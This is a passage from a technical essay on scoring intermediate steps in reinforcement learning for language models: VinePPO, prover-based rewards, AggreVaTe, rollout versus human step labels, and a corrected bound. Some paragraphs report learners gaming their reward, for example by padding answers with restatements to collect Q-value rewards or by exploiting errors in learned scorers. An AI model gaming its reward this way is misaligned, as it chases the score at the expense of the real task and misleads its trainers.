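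Xi and colleagues also avoid finishing the task many times from every state. Their scorer learns instead from the differences between its own successive predictions along an attempt. Each difference is the reward for a step plus the discounted prediction for that step, minus the prediction for the step before. This is the bracket in SARSA's rule, shifted back by one step. The training target combines a run of these differences, with less weight on later ones, and at the last step it is the final result. Xi and colleagues report that their scorer was more than eight times as compute-efficient as the alternatives they tested. On WebShop's shopping tasks, with the widest beam search, a 3-billion-parameter learner scored 76.0 using their scorer and 54.5 using one that predicted promise alone.

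### A bonus that repeats the lesson

Since the policy gradient already contains $A^{\pi}$, a trainer who also pays the learner its own advantage as an extra reward is paying for the same thing twice. Suppose the trainer adds $\alpha A^{\pi}(s,a)$ to the reward for each step, where $\alpha$ now sets the size of the bonus. The bonuses for later steps have an average of zero, because a player's own advantages always do. The expected weight on the step is therefore

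$$A^{\pi}(s,a) + \alpha A^{\pi}(s,a) = (1+\alpha)\,A^{\pi}(s,a)$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$, the average update points in the same direction as before and is 1.5 times as large. Raising the learning rate would have had the same effect.

This is a sound objection to the bonus, but it doesn't apply to VinePPO, which replaces a poor estimate of the advantage and adds no extra reward. Better estimates also help where training uses only final results. Suppose the novice moves to A and then loses, as it does half the time. Training on that one result makes the move to A less likely, even though the move was progress. The average approaches the correct +0.20 only over many attempts. Rollouts from A and from the start give an estimate near +0.20 immediately, regardless of how the original attempt ended.

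Scoring by the learner's own value can make the training signal less noisy, but on average it adds no information beyond the final results. A bonus that does add information has to come from a different finisher, which is why Setlur and colleagues use a separate prover policy.

### A learner that never succeeds

If the learner fails from every state, $V^{\pi}$ is 0 everywhere and so is every advantage. These scores are correct, but the learner can't learn anything from them. Very rare success has almost the same effect. If one rollout in 10,000 succeeds, the chance that nine rollouts from a state all fail is more than 99.9%.

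Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, tested whether training methods with step-level scores can escape from this position. They used a star-shaped graph with ten arms of ten nodes each. The model receives a list of the links and must write out the path from the centre to the end of a particular arm. Their learner, a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters, never produced a correct path. They trained it with four methods:

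- a version of GRPO that uses only final results;
- VinePPO;
- the progress rewards of Setlur and colleagues, which use another policy's advantages;
- a method that rewards the model for getting at least one of several attempts right.

All four stayed at zero. VinePPO did so even with more rollouts per state, or when trained for about five times as long as the methods without step-level scores. The extra rollouts all failed too, so the estimated value was 0 before and after every step.

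Prakash and Buvanesh tried two stronger models as provers to finish the learner's partial solutions. These models solved about 65% and 85% of the hard graphs, and they produced non-zero advantages, and so a training signal, for roughly half of the steps or more. The learner still never succeeded, and its answers often degenerated into repeated words or characters. Prakash and Buvanesh suspect that the provers behaved too differently from the learner.

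Ordinary GRPO-style training on final results did eventually teach the learner to solve the hard graphs when half of the training graphs were easier ones, with five arms of five nodes. Much easier graphs didn't help. With two arms of five nodes, the learner learned to check only two arms, and with five arms of two nodes, it learned to look up the answer without searching. A mixture of all the sizes worked, so the trainer didn't need to know in advance which size would help.

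Faulty code probably doesn't explain the failures, even though Prakash and Buvanesh had to write some of the methods themselves. All four methods worked on graphs with three arms of three nodes, where the learner started with about 20% success, and VinePPO needed fewer rounds than the GRPO variant. The evidence comes from one artificial task and one small model, and whether the results carry over to mathematics or programming remains open.

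The study doesn't support best-play scores either. A model that follows the wrong arm can go back and try another, so $V^*$ would be 1 for almost every step and would distinguish good steps from bad ones no better than the learner's zeros did.

### Labels for a learner that has changed

Labels based on $V^{\pi}$ go out of date as the learner improves, and old labels can mislead it. Suppose coaching raises the novice's chance of success from B from 0.10 to 0.80. The old label still ranks B below A, so a novice who trains on it will learn to avoid B even though B is now the better move.

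Old values remain useful for a limited purpose if they are exact. Let a new policy $\pi'$ make an attempt, and add up the old policy's advantages along the way. The intermediate values cancel, as they do in reward shaping, and the sum is the final result minus $V^{\pi}(s_0)$. Averaged over many attempts, this gives

$$V^{\pi'}(s_0) - V^{\pi}(s_0) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}\left[\sum_t A^{\pi}(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

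A new policy that chooses only steps whose advantage under the old policy is zero or more can't be worse than the old one. If the novice starts moving to A every time and otherwise plays as before, it gains the full +0.20 and goes from 0.30 to 0.50. Repeated rounds of scoring and training can build on this, since each round starts from a better player. But each set of labels only ensures that the new player is no worse than the one that was scored, so further progress needs new labels.

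A trained reward model also becomes less reliable as the learner reaches unfamiliar states. In one of Choudhury's runs, the agent's success rate fell from 82% to 70% after 400 training steps, while its score from the reward model kept rising. Using an ensemble of reward models did not reveal the problem, because all of their scores rose too. Choudhury names two possible causes: the agent may have drifted away from the one that produced the labels, or 10,000 rollouts may have been too few to train the reward model. The run was part of a test of the second cause, so it is weak evidence about the first. Across the three rounds of training, however, success levelled off within each round and rose again after Choudhury retrained the reward model on new rollouts. Choudhury also penalised the agent for changing too much from its previous version, to keep it in states where the scores were still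 accurate.

VinePPO avoids stale labels by making new rollouts in every round, which accounts for much of its computation. But even with fresh labels, a novice that avoids B because of its low value gets no practice there. Its chance of success from B may therefore stay at 0.10, and each new set of rollouts will then correctly give B a low value for that novice.

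## Scoring by another policy's chance of finishing

A better player's rollouts can show that B is a strong position even when the novice's own rollouts can't. If the evaluator assumes that another policy $\mu$ will finish the work, it scores each state by $V^{\mu}$, and the novice gets credit for reaching B before it can win from there. This helps only if the novice then learns to win from B.

### An expert takes over

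The idea comes from imitation learning, in which a learner copies an expert. Simple copying treats every disagreement with the expert as equally bad. Ross and Bagnell (2014), in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*, illustrate the problem with the example of a learner driving a car near a cliff. Once the car has gone over the edge, the expert would hold the wheel straight, which is easy to copy. A learner trained only to agree with the expert may therefore learn to drive off the cliff.

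Their method, AggreVaTe, scores an action by what the rest of the task would cost if the expert took over immediately afterwards. Each example takes one run:

1. The learner performs the task up to a random moment.
2. It tries some action there.
3. The expert takes over until the end, and the program records the cost from the tried action onwards.
4. The program adds the result to the examples from all earlier rounds and trains the learner to choose actions with low recorded costs.

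Because the learner plays the first part, the examples include states that its own mistakes lead to. The method needs many runs, since each whole run yields only one example, whereas simple copying gets one from every step.

Let $J$ be the average total cost of a task with $T$ steps. With unlimited data and many rounds, the best learner found satisfies

$$J(\text{learner}) \le J(\text{expert}) + T\epsilon$$

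Here $\epsilon$ is the average extra cost per step, measured with the expert finishing the task, of the best policy the learner can represent. If the learner can choose almost as well as the expert in every state it visits, $\epsilon$ is small and the learner ends up almost as good.

If it can't, the method may fail badly. In Ross and Bagnell's example, two roads lead to a goal. One is short and narrow, with cliffs on both sides, and the other is longer but safe. The expert takes the narrow road. The learner would always fall off it eventually, but could manage the safe road. AggreVaTe gives a good score to the turn onto the narrow road because the expert would reach the goal from there, so the learner takes it and falls. The novice has the same problem at B when a strong player supplies the scores.

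Ross and Bagnell suggest swapping the roles when no policy the learner can represent matches the expert. The expert plays the first part, and the learner finishes. The scores then measure the learner's own ability, but the expert decides which states it practises from. A strong player could repeatedly place the novice at B, so that it practises there without being scored as if it already wins from there. This version is guaranteed only to match policies that visit roughly the same states as the expert.

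### Adding a prover's progress

In October 2024, Setlur and colleagues adapted the expert's takeover to language models that solve mathematics problems. They combine the progress of this second policy, the prover, with the learner's own results. The effective reward for a step is

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) + \alpha A^{\mu}(s,a)$$

The first term, $Q^{\pi}$, is the learner's own chance of success after the step. The second is the change in the prover's chance of success, multiplied by a weight $\alpha$. AggreVaTe uses only the expert's costs, so it aims to match the expert. Including $Q^{\pi}$ in the reward allows the learner to surpass its prover.

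The table applies this reward to the two-move example, with the novice as the learner and the strong player as the prover.

| Weight $\alpha$ | Reward for the move to A | Reward for the move to B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.00 | 0.40 |

The novice learns to prefer A when the weight is below 5 and B when it is above 5. The weight controls how much the score assumes the prover's competence instead of the learner's. Setlur and colleagues chose the weight by testing several values on held-out problems. They used 0.2 to 0.5 for search and 3 to 5 for reinforcement learning, although the effect of a given weight depends on how large the prover's advantages are.

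A prover that always succeeds is useless for this purpose because its chance of success is 1 before and after every step, which makes $A^{\mu}$ 0. $A^{\mu}$ is also 0 everywhere for a prover that never succeeds. In both cases only $Q^{\pi}$ is left, so the learner trains on its own results alone. Using the learner's own policy as the prover adds nothing on average either, since a bonus of $A^{\pi}$ only makes the same update larger. A useful prover has to differ from the learner and succeed more often after some of the learner's steps than after others.

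### How strong the prover should be

One way to build such a prover is to give the learner several attempts. A best-of-$K$ policy writes $K$ solutions and keeps a correct one if there is any. If the learner succeeds with probability $q$ after a step, and the selection is perfect, the best-of-$K$ policy succeeds with probability

$$Q^{\mu} = 1 - (1-q)^K$$

Suppose the learner succeeds 5% of the time after one step and 15% of the time after another.

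| Attempts $K$ | Success after the weaker step | Success after the better step | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 32 | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.19 |
| 128 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.001 |

Extra attempts first widen the gap and then close it, because with enough attempts the prover succeeds after either step. The most useful $K$ depends on the learner. If the learner's chances of finishing after the two steps were 0.50 and 0.70, the gap would be 0.20 with one attempt and only 0.05 with four. A prover that suits a weak learner can therefore become too strong as the learner improves.

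Best-of-$K$ provers never reverse the learner's own ranking of two steps from the same state, since a higher $q$ always gives a higher $Q^{\mu}$. They also need no extra rollouts, because the formula turns an estimate of the learner's value into the prover's. But if $q$ is 0 after every step, $Q^{\mu}$ is 0 for any $K$, so these provers can't help a learner that never succeeds.

### The theorem and a correction

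Setlur and colleagues also give a general condition for a good prover. It should distinguish the learner's possible steps by giving them clearly different advantages, and its judgements should not conflict too much with the learner's own advantages. They call such a prover complementary. Their theorem turns this into a lower bound on how much one small update improves the learner. With $\eta$ as the size of the update and $\alpha = 1$, the bound that matches their explanation is

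$$\text{gain} \;\gtrsim\; \eta\, \mathbb{E}_{s}\left[\, \mathrm{Var}_{a\sim\pi}\, A^{\mu}(s,a) + \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\, A^{\mu}(s,a)A^{\pi}(s,a) \,\right]$$

The sign $\gtrsim$ means "at least a constant times". The variance measures how well the prover distinguishes the steps that the learner takes. The second term, alignment, is positive when the prover and the learner tend to agree about which steps help, and negative when they tend to disagree. The prover's overall success rate does not appear in the formula, so Setlur and colleagues conclude that a weak prover can improve a stronger learner.

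The proof contains a sign error, however, and the bound does not hold in general. At one point the proof has the new policy minus the old one where the algebra gives the old minus the new. A direct calculation shows what should replace the bound. The update multiplies the probability of each step by $\exp\left(\eta\,[A^{\pi} + \alpha A^{\mu}]\right)$ and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. For a small $\eta$, the probability of step $a$ changes by about

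$$\eta\,\pi(a \mid s)\left[A^{\pi}(s,a) + \alpha A^{\mu}(s,a) - \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{b\sim\pi}A^{\mu}(s,b)\right]$$

The improvement is the average of the old advantages under the new policy. Since the old advantages average to zero under the old policy, this leaves

$$\text{gain} \approx \eta\, \mathbb{E}_{s}\left[\, \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi} A^{\pi}(s,a)^2 + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi} A^{\mu}(s,a)A^{\pi}(s,a) \,\right]$$

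The variance of the prover's advantages is no longer a separate term. To see why it can't be, suppose the learner has a one-in-a-million chance of success after either of two steps, while the prover's chance is 0.9 after the first and 0.1 after the second. The prover distinguishes the steps very well, but the learner gains nothing yet by switching to the first step, because its own chance of finishing is the same after both.

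The alignment term depends on how strongly the prover's and learner's advantages agree and on how widely each set is spread, so a prover that agrees with the learner helps more if it also separates the steps more. When $q$ is very small, a best-of-$K$ prover makes the gaps between steps about $K$ times as large, and the alignment term grows by the same factor. A misaligned prover can reduce the gain. For the novice and the strong player, the learner's own term is 0.04 and the alignment term is −0.008, so the gain disappears at $\alpha = 5$, where the rewards for A and B were equal.

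Both formulas measure only the gain from a single update. The main reason for using a prover is that it is supposed to lead the learner to states where it can learn something new later, and experiments are needed to find out whether it does.

### What the experiments found

The simplest experiment by Setlur and colleagues uses an artificial task in which the learner writes ten symbols and succeeds if a hidden sequence, such as 3 6 0 3 5, appears among them. The prover is a small program that favours the correct next symbol when the latest symbols match the start of the hidden sequence. Its strength is adjustable, and a stronger prover favours that symbol more heavily.

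The learner began by imitating a program of strength 5. With a prover of strength 10, it reached 100% success within 350 rounds of training, whereas training on final results alone was ineffective. Only provers with strengths between about 8 and 15 helped. Weaker provers rarely completed the sequence even when the learner started it correctly, and stronger provers completed it almost equally often from any start. The values in this experiment were almost exact, so errors in a trained scorer can't explain the pattern.

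The main experiments used the 2, 9 and 27 billion parameter versions of the language model Gemma 2 on MATH, a set of competition-style problems. For each learner, Setlur and colleagues collected more than 300,000 partial solutions, estimated the value of each from 20 rollouts, and trained a model to predict the values. They call the resulting scorer a process advantage verifier.

| Use of the scores | Learner | Provers compared | Best prover |
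| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Beam search | 2B | The learner with 2 to 32 attempts | Best of 4 |
| Beam search | 2B | 2B, 9B and 27B | 9B |
| Beam search | 9B | 2B, 9B and 27B | 27B |
| Beam search | 27B | 2B, 9B and 27B | 9B |
| Reinforcement learning | 2B | 2B and 9B | 2B |
| Reinforcement learning | 9B | 2B and 9B | 2B |

In search, the best-of-4 prover beat best-of-2 and best-of-32 at every beam width. Search with prover scores was over 8% more accurate than writing complete solutions and choosing among them with an outcome reward model. In reinforcement learning, training with the prover's bonus raised accuracy by more than 6% over training on final results and needed five to six times fewer samples.

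These results are evidence against simply choosing the strongest available prover. They are weaker evidence that a weak prover beats a strong one in general, because for the 27B learner in search, the 27B prover was the learner itself. The 9B model's progress scores therefore beat the learner's own, not those of a second strong model.

The 2B learner's success with a 2B prover may have another explanation. That learner started from the same 2B model after some further training on correct solutions, so its own advantages were probably close to the prover's at first. Part of the benefit may have come from less noisy estimates of the learner's own progress, which is how VinePPO improves training without a prover. The reinforcement learning experiments did not include a learner trained on equally good estimates of its own advantages, so they can't separate the two effects. This explanation fits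 the 9B learner with the 2B prover less well.

Both provers stayed fixed and fell behind their learners within a few updates, but their scores continued to help. Setlur and colleagues attribute the benefit to exploration. Training on final results penalizes every step of a failed attempt, whereas a prover's scores can reward a good early step even if the learner later fails. In support of this, learners trained with provers and combined with search solved many problems within 16 or 32 tries that the original model had failed to solve in 256.

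The prover may also correct errors in the scorer. On partial solutions by the 9B model, the effective reward predicted the final result better than the estimate of $Q^{\pi}$ did, especially in the early steps. This would be impossible with exact values, because $Q^{\pi}$ is by definition this learner's chance of success. The prover's score must therefore have made up for some of the errors in the estimate.

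Researchers still choose provers by trial and error. Setlur and colleagues kept the prover fixed during training, and they leave open how to design good provers automatically for a learner that keeps changing.

### When the choice of prover cancels out

These experiments seem to conflict with a later proof by Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025). *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* shows that the advantages of any policy can serve as step rewards. A learner that maximises the sum of these advantages learns the best policy for the original task, even if the advantages come from a weak policy.

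The reason is the cancellation that also makes potential-based shaping safe. When a language model writes a solution, each step leads to exactly one next state, so the prover's advantages over a whole attempt add up to the final result $R$ minus the prover's value at the start:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} A^{\mu}(s_t,a_t) = R - V^{\mu}(s_0)$$

The learner can't change the prover's value at the start, so maximising the total bonus is the same as maximising the result. Jia and colleagues prove that this holds on average when chance affects the next state. They also show that the loss from using estimated advantages is small if the estimates are accurate across the steps any policy might take. This includes bad steps, since an overestimate could lead the learner to take one. The possible loss grows with the length of the task.

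Q-values have no such guarantee. Jia and colleagues prove that for some task with total rewards between 0 and 1, a learner that maximises the sum of a policy's Q-values falls short of the best result by at least 1/3. To see how this can happen, suppose a prover succeeds 90% of the time from any unfinished solution. With Q-values as rewards, a step that only restates the question earns 0.9, so five restatements followed by a wrong answer earn 4.5. A correct solution in two steps earns only 0.9 + 1 = 1.9. With advantages as rewards, the restatements earn 0, the wrong attempt totals −0.9 and the correct one totals +0.1.

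Setlur and colleagues saw a similar failure in practice. When they used $Q^{\mu}$ in place of $A^{\mu}$, with strong provers, the learner began every answer by writing "rephrase the problem" and restating it. In the four examples they print, a short attempt at a solution follows, and at least two of the answers are wrong. They attribute the failure to noise. In their update, $Q^{\mu}$ and $A^{\mu}$ differ by the same amount for every step from a given state, so using one or the other gives the same update on average. But a real training run samples only a few steps from each state, and under $Q^{\mu}$ a restatement gets a positive reward whenever it is sampled.

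For a learner that maximises the total, then, the choice of prover can affect how fast it learns and what it explores, but not the policy it would ideally reach. Whether it affects even those depends on how the training method assigns credit to single steps. Many methods credit a step with all the rewards that follow it. From step $t$ onwards, the prover's bonuses add up to $R - V^{\mu}(s_t)$. The second part is the same for every step the learner might take from $s_t$, so it doesn't favour any of them. The average update is then proportional to

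$$(1+\alpha)\,A^{\pi}(s_t,a_t)$$

and the prover has dropped out. It can still make the updates more or less noisy, but on average they are the same as training on final results with a larger step size.

Setlur and colleagues avoid this by crediting each step only with its own $A^{\mu}$ and ignoring the bonuses that follow. The prover then influences what the learner tries, but the proof by Jia and colleagues no longer applies. Suppose a learner has become as good as it can be at finishing, and must choose between a step that always leads to success and one that leads to success 90% of the time. The prover's chances after these steps are 0.1 and 0.9. The effective reward favours the worse step whenever $0.8\alpha$ is more than 0.1, so for any weight $\alpha$ above 0.125. Reducing the weight towards zero late in training would remove this error, because the reward would then depend only on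 the learner's own results.

### Later tests of prover rewards

Lee, Hong and Lee (2026), in *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information*, tested prover rewards independently, as a baseline for their own method, which needs less computation. They labelled steps from 80,000 solutions in two ways. The plain labels came from eight rollouts by an 8-billion-parameter model. The prover labels added the progress of a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model, estimated from four more rollouts. They then trained a 4-billion-parameter scorer on each set of labels.

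The prover labels produced the better scorer on most measures. On ProcessBench, a test of finding the first wrong step in a solution, the score rose from 27.7 to 36.6. On PRMBench, which tests several kinds of step-level judgement, it rose from 38.8 to 49.6. When the scorers picked the best of eight answers to problems from MATH500, accuracy rose from 45.4% to 47.2%. The prover labels did not improve a fourth measure, how reliably the scorer ranked correct steps above incorrect ones.

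This replication is useful but partial. The prover labels used twelve rollouts instead of eight and 2.38 times as many generated tokens (the word fragments that language models write), so some of the gain may come from the extra sampling. Lee and colleagues didn't train a learner on the scores, so they didn't test the claim that provers improve exploration.

Their own method mostly avoids rollouts. It measures how much a step raises a model's probability for the correct answer compared with plausible wrong answers. A version that still uses rollouts for the first step used 18% as many tokens as plain labelling, and scored 36.8 on ProcessBench and 60.7 on PRMBench. Estimating a prover's chance of finishing may therefore not be worth the computation when training a scorer to find errors.

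*Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025) extends the idea to models that make several attempts at a problem within one long piece of reasoning, and measures progress between attempts instead of between steps. The prover can be another language model that guesses the best answer from the work so far, or the learner itself, made to stop thinking and answer. In the second case, the prover has all of the learner's knowledge but no more time, so an attempt earns credit only if it improves the answer the learner could give immediately.

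On the graph task where the learner never succeeded, Prakash and Buvanesh's stronger provers supplied a training signal, but the learner still failed. *VeriGate* (2026) points out that learned step scores can be biased or badly calibrated and that a learner may exploit their errors, whereas a reliable check of the final answer is hard to exploit. This is a reason to keep the final result in the reward, as Setlur and colleagues do.

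### A finisher close to the reference model

The log-ratio score in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* needs neither rollouts nor a separate prover. It assumes training with a penalty of strength $\beta$ for straying from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually an earlier version of the learner. The best policy under that objective satisfies

$$\tilde{\pi}(a \mid s) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\, \exp\left(\tilde{A}(s,a)/\beta\right)$$

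Here $\tilde{A}$ is the advantage in the task with the penalty included. Solving for it gives the score, which the paper calls the progress advantage:

$$\tilde{A}(s,a) = \beta \log \frac{\tilde{\pi}(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)}$$

If the trained model gives an action a probability of 0.6 and the reference model gives it 0.2, the score is $\beta \log 3$, or about $1.1\beta$.

The evaluator assumes that the rest of the task will be done by the best policy that stays near the reference model. How competent that policy is depends on how strongly training penalizes moving away from the reference model. It is close to a perfect player if the penalty is very small and almost identical to the reference model if the penalty is very large. Developers usually choose the penalty's strength for other reasons.

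The paper assumes that publicly released models are close to the optimum that the identity requires. It acknowledges that this is hard to test because developers rarely publish their training details. Developers also rarely publish the exact reference model, so users often have to substitute a related one.

A controlled experiment shows that this substitution can make the score worse at identifying successful attempts. The researchers trained a model with 3 billion parameters on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, and used the score to choose one of 128 attempts at each of 64 puzzles. With the true reference model, the chosen attempt was successful every time. With the base model as a substitute, the chosen attempt succeeded only 4.1 percentage points more often than a random one. On a second game, in which moves sometimes fail by chance, the choice of reference made little difference.

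Even with substitutes, the method worked fairly well on agent tasks. On four benchmarks, the researchers used it to choose the best of eight attempts. For a Gemma model with 4 billion parameters, the average success rate rose from 33.1% with a random choice to 38.8%, and a perfect selector would have reached 45.4%. For a Qwen model with 9 billion parameters, it rose from 54.7% to 62.1%, and a perfect selector would have reached 67.5%. The researchers picked the best way of combining token scores for each task, which inflates these results somewhat, but they report that one fixed rule also beat the other methods.

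The score can also carry over from one model to another. When the Gemma model scored the Qwen model's attempts at airline customer-service tasks, a successful attempt outranked a failed one about 75% of the time, compared with 72% when the Qwen model scored its own attempts. With only 50 tasks the difference means little, but the score evidently doesn't depend much on which model wrote the attempt. These tests, like the choice among eight attempts, used finished work, so they show that the score can distinguish good attempts from bad ones afterwards, but not how well it predicts which model could complete an unfinished one.

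## Scoring whether the step is correct, whoever finishes

Suppose a solution factors 10101 into 3 × 7 × 481 and then treats 481 as prime. A strong model that took over might notice that 481 is 13 × 37, and a weak one might not, but the claim is false either way. Xie and colleagues use a case like this to argue that a step's score should not depend on what happens after it. The same score then applies to every learner and stays valid as learners improve.

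Scoring whether each step is correct also catches answers that are right by luck. For *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), experts looked for the first error in solutions by twelve language models. Among solutions with a correct final answer, they found a faulty step in 3.5% for grade-school problems, 18.8% for competition problems, and 32.2% and 51.8% for two harder sets. A forecast of success should rate these attempts highly because they reached the correct answer, but anyone who wants to reuse the reasoning needs to know about the faulty step.

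Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* that a process reward model trained on rollouts produces something closer to a forecast of the final result than a judgement of the current step.

### How people labelled steps

The best-known human labels come from *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), in which people labeled about 800,000 steps from 75,000 solutions to mathematics problems, all written by a model built on GPT-4. The dataset, PRM800K, is still a standard reference for step-level judgement. Labelers saw the correct final answer but no worked solution, since a worked solution might have biased them towards one approach.

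A step counted as negative unless it was correct, reasonable, appropriate in context and easy to verify. A step that met all four conditions counted as positive if it made progress towards the solution and neutral if it didn't. In an example that OpenAI published with the data, the task is to find the greatest common factor of 20! and 200,000. The first step only restates the task, so it got a neutral label. The third step got a negative label because it factors 200,000 as $2^9 \cdot 5^4$, which equals 320,000.

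PRM800K therefore records some progress as well as correctness. Early labelling showed why both were needed. Labelers worked through solutions one step at a time and continued from any acceptable step, but some solutions got stuck in neutral steps that were reasonable and made almost no progress. Lightman and colleagues then switched to giving labelers complete solutions and had them stop at the first negative step in each.

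Stopping at the first error avoids having to judge later steps that build on it. If a solution wrongly finds that $x = 2$ and then does flawless algebra with that value, Zheng and colleagues consider it debatable whether the later steps are correct. They ask only for the first error, as do Gadetsky and colleagues. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* labels the whole solution so far, so once it contains an error, every longer version does too.

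The labels still depend on who reads the solution, though not on who will finish it. In the second phase, labelers were allowed about 30 seconds to verify a step, and they were supposed to give a true step a bad rating if it needed pencil and paper, because it was poorly explained. They were also supposed to consider whether a smart human might try the step. If the problem was to find the last digit of $2^{10000}$, working out the first few powers of 2 earned the top rating, but somewhere between the sixth and the tenth, labelers were meant to start downgrading further powers as stalling. A quicker reader would presumably see the pattern and lose patience sooner.

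Experts also have trouble judging solutions. Zheng and colleagues recruited annotators with doctoral-level mathematics, but gave them reference solutions because they hesitated when they were unsure how to solve a problem. Even then, the researchers discarded about 30% of the solutions the annotators were checking, mostly because no three of up to five annotators agreed on where the first error was.

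The human labels worked well for choosing answers. A scorer trained on PRM800K picked a correct solution for 78.2% of test problems, from up to 1,860 candidates each. Counting neutral steps as negative instead of positive lowered this only to 77.4%. In a more controlled comparison, where a large scorer supplied the labels for smaller ones, scorers trained on step labels did better than those trained on final-result labels at every amount of data. But the candidates were finished solutions, so these tests couldn't show whether correctness is a good guide to unfinished ones.

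### Wrong steps that pass and right steps that fail

Human labels are expensive, so many developers use rollouts instead. They usually use the hard estimate, which counts a step as correct if any rollout succeeds. This gives a false positive when the step is wrong but the completing model, which does the rollouts, corrects the error later, and a false negative when the step is right but that model fails in every rollout.

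Xie and colleagues describe a scorer trained on rollout labels that overrated a false step and underrated a correct one. It gave 89 out of 100 to a step that wrongly treats 481 as prime, but only 40 to a step in a base 3 subtraction that correctly converts 212 to 23 in base 10. After they corrected the labels, the false step scored 36 and the correct one 89.

A stronger completing model lowers the chance that a right step fails but raises the chance that a wrong step passes. Let $q$ be the model's chance of finishing correctly after a right step and $r$ its chance after a wrong one. With eight rollouts, a right step fails with probability $(1-q)^8$ and a wrong step passes with probability $1-(1-r)^8$. The table uses invented values of $q$ and $r$.

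| Completing model | $q$ | $r$ | Right step fails | Wrong step passes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weak | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.43 | 0.08 |
| Middling | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.004 | 0.34 |
| Strong | 0.90 | 0.30 | below 0.001 | 0.94 |

A stronger model produces fewer false negatives but more false positives, and so do extra rollouts. We therefore have no reason to expect the largest model to give the best labels.

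Xie and colleagues compared labels from seven completing models with the human labels in PRM800K. They measured agreement by F1, which combines precision and recall and equals 1 for perfect agreement. They then had a 7-billion-parameter judge read the successful rollouts and count as failures those that succeeded only by correcting the step in question.

| Completing model | F1, plain rollouts | F1, self-corrected rollouts counted as failures |
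| --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics, 1.5B, base | 0.698 | 0.731 |
| Mathematics, 1.5B, instruction-tuned | 0.650 | 0.717 |
| Mathematics, 7B, base | 0.674 | 0.726 |
| Mathematics, 7B, instruction-tuned | 0.671 | 0.729 |
| General, 7B | 0.521 | 0.685 |
| General, 14B | 0.551 | 0.687 |
| General, 32B | 0.549 | 0.680 |

The smallest base model's labels matched human labels best, and the 32B model did no better than the 14B one. Removing self-corrected rollouts raised F1 by 3.3 to 16.4 points and shrank the gap between the best and worst completing models from 0.18 to 0.05. Much of the difference between the models therefore came from how often they repaired mistakes. About a third of the labels still disagreed with the human ones after this correction.

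False negatives are harder to remove, because a failed ending doesn't show whether an earlier step caused the failure. Xie and colleagues trained a scorer on the corrected labels, then changed the labels that strongly conflicted with its predictions, over several rounds. Its average score on ProcessBench rose from 30.4 with plain rollout labels to 44.3 with the judge's corrections and 57.4 after the extra rounds. The benefit was smaller for choosing among eight answers, where the final scorer picked a correct one 75.9% of the time, compared with 75.8% for a simple majority vote.

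### Where rollout labels held up

Zhang and colleagues, who work on Alibaba's Qwen models, trained 7-billion-parameter scorers on three kinds of labels. The rollout and language-model labels covered the same 860,000 solutions, while the human labels covered about 264,000 samples from PRM800K. The first five columns of results show scores on ProcessBench and its four problem sets, ordered from grade-school to olympiad level. The last column gives the average accuracy when the scorer picks one of eight answers.

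| Source of labels | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average | Best of eight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rollouts | 74.0 | 47.3 | 19.4 | 19.8 | 40.1 | 65.9 |
| Language model | 60.9 | 49.5 | 39.4 | 36.1 | 46.5 | 65.3 |
| People | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 | 64.9 |

Training on human labels produced the best error-finder overall with the least data, but training on rollout labels did best on the easiest problems. The ProcessBench score combines how often a scorer finds the first error in a faulty solution with how often it accepts a correct solution. On OlympiadBench, the scorer trained on rollouts accepted 41% of correct solutions, while the one trained on a language model's labels accepted 97%. False negatives would produce this pattern, because when the completing model often fails at hard problems, correct steps get labeled as wrong and the scorer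 learns to reject them.

There was also evidence of false positives when Zhang and colleagues tested scorers on solutions that reach the right answer through a wrong step. A scorer trained on Math-Shepherd, a public set of rollout labels, found the error in 3.8% of cases on average, and one trained on PRM800K found it in 38.2%.

The scorer trained on rollout labels also did best at picking one of eight answers. That test counts only whether the final answer is correct, which is what rollouts estimate, so it can penalise a strict scorer for rejecting a correct answer reached by faulty reasoning. But the lead was only one point, and a majority vote beat all three scorers with 66.2%.

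The two kinds of score also have to be combined differently. Lightman and colleagues multiply the step scores to estimate the chance that every step is correct. Multiplying forecasts makes no sense, because if the chance of success stays at 0.5 through three steps, the product is 0.125 but the chance is still 0.5. Zhang and colleagues selected better answers with scorers trained on rollouts when they used only the last step's score.

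If developers must use rollouts, Zhang and colleagues recommend marking a step correct when any of eight rollouts succeeds, since every stricter threshold they tried gave worse results. They also kept only the solutions for which rollouts and a language model agreed on where the first error was. This left about 40% of the data, and a scorer trained on it found errors about as well as one trained on all the language model's labels.

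### Correcting for the completing model

*SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compared rollout labels from four completing models with the human labels in ProcessBench to see where the rollout labels go wrong. Labels that placed the first error too early were concentrated on problems the completing model rarely solved. For a strong mathematics model, labels that placed the error too late were concentrated on problems the model usually solved.

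Their correction divides the completing model's success rate after a step by its success rate on the whole problem. If $\mu$ is the completing model, the corrected label is

$$\hat{c}(s_t) = \min\left(\frac{V^{\mu}(s_t)}{V^{\mu}(s_0)},\ 1\right)$$

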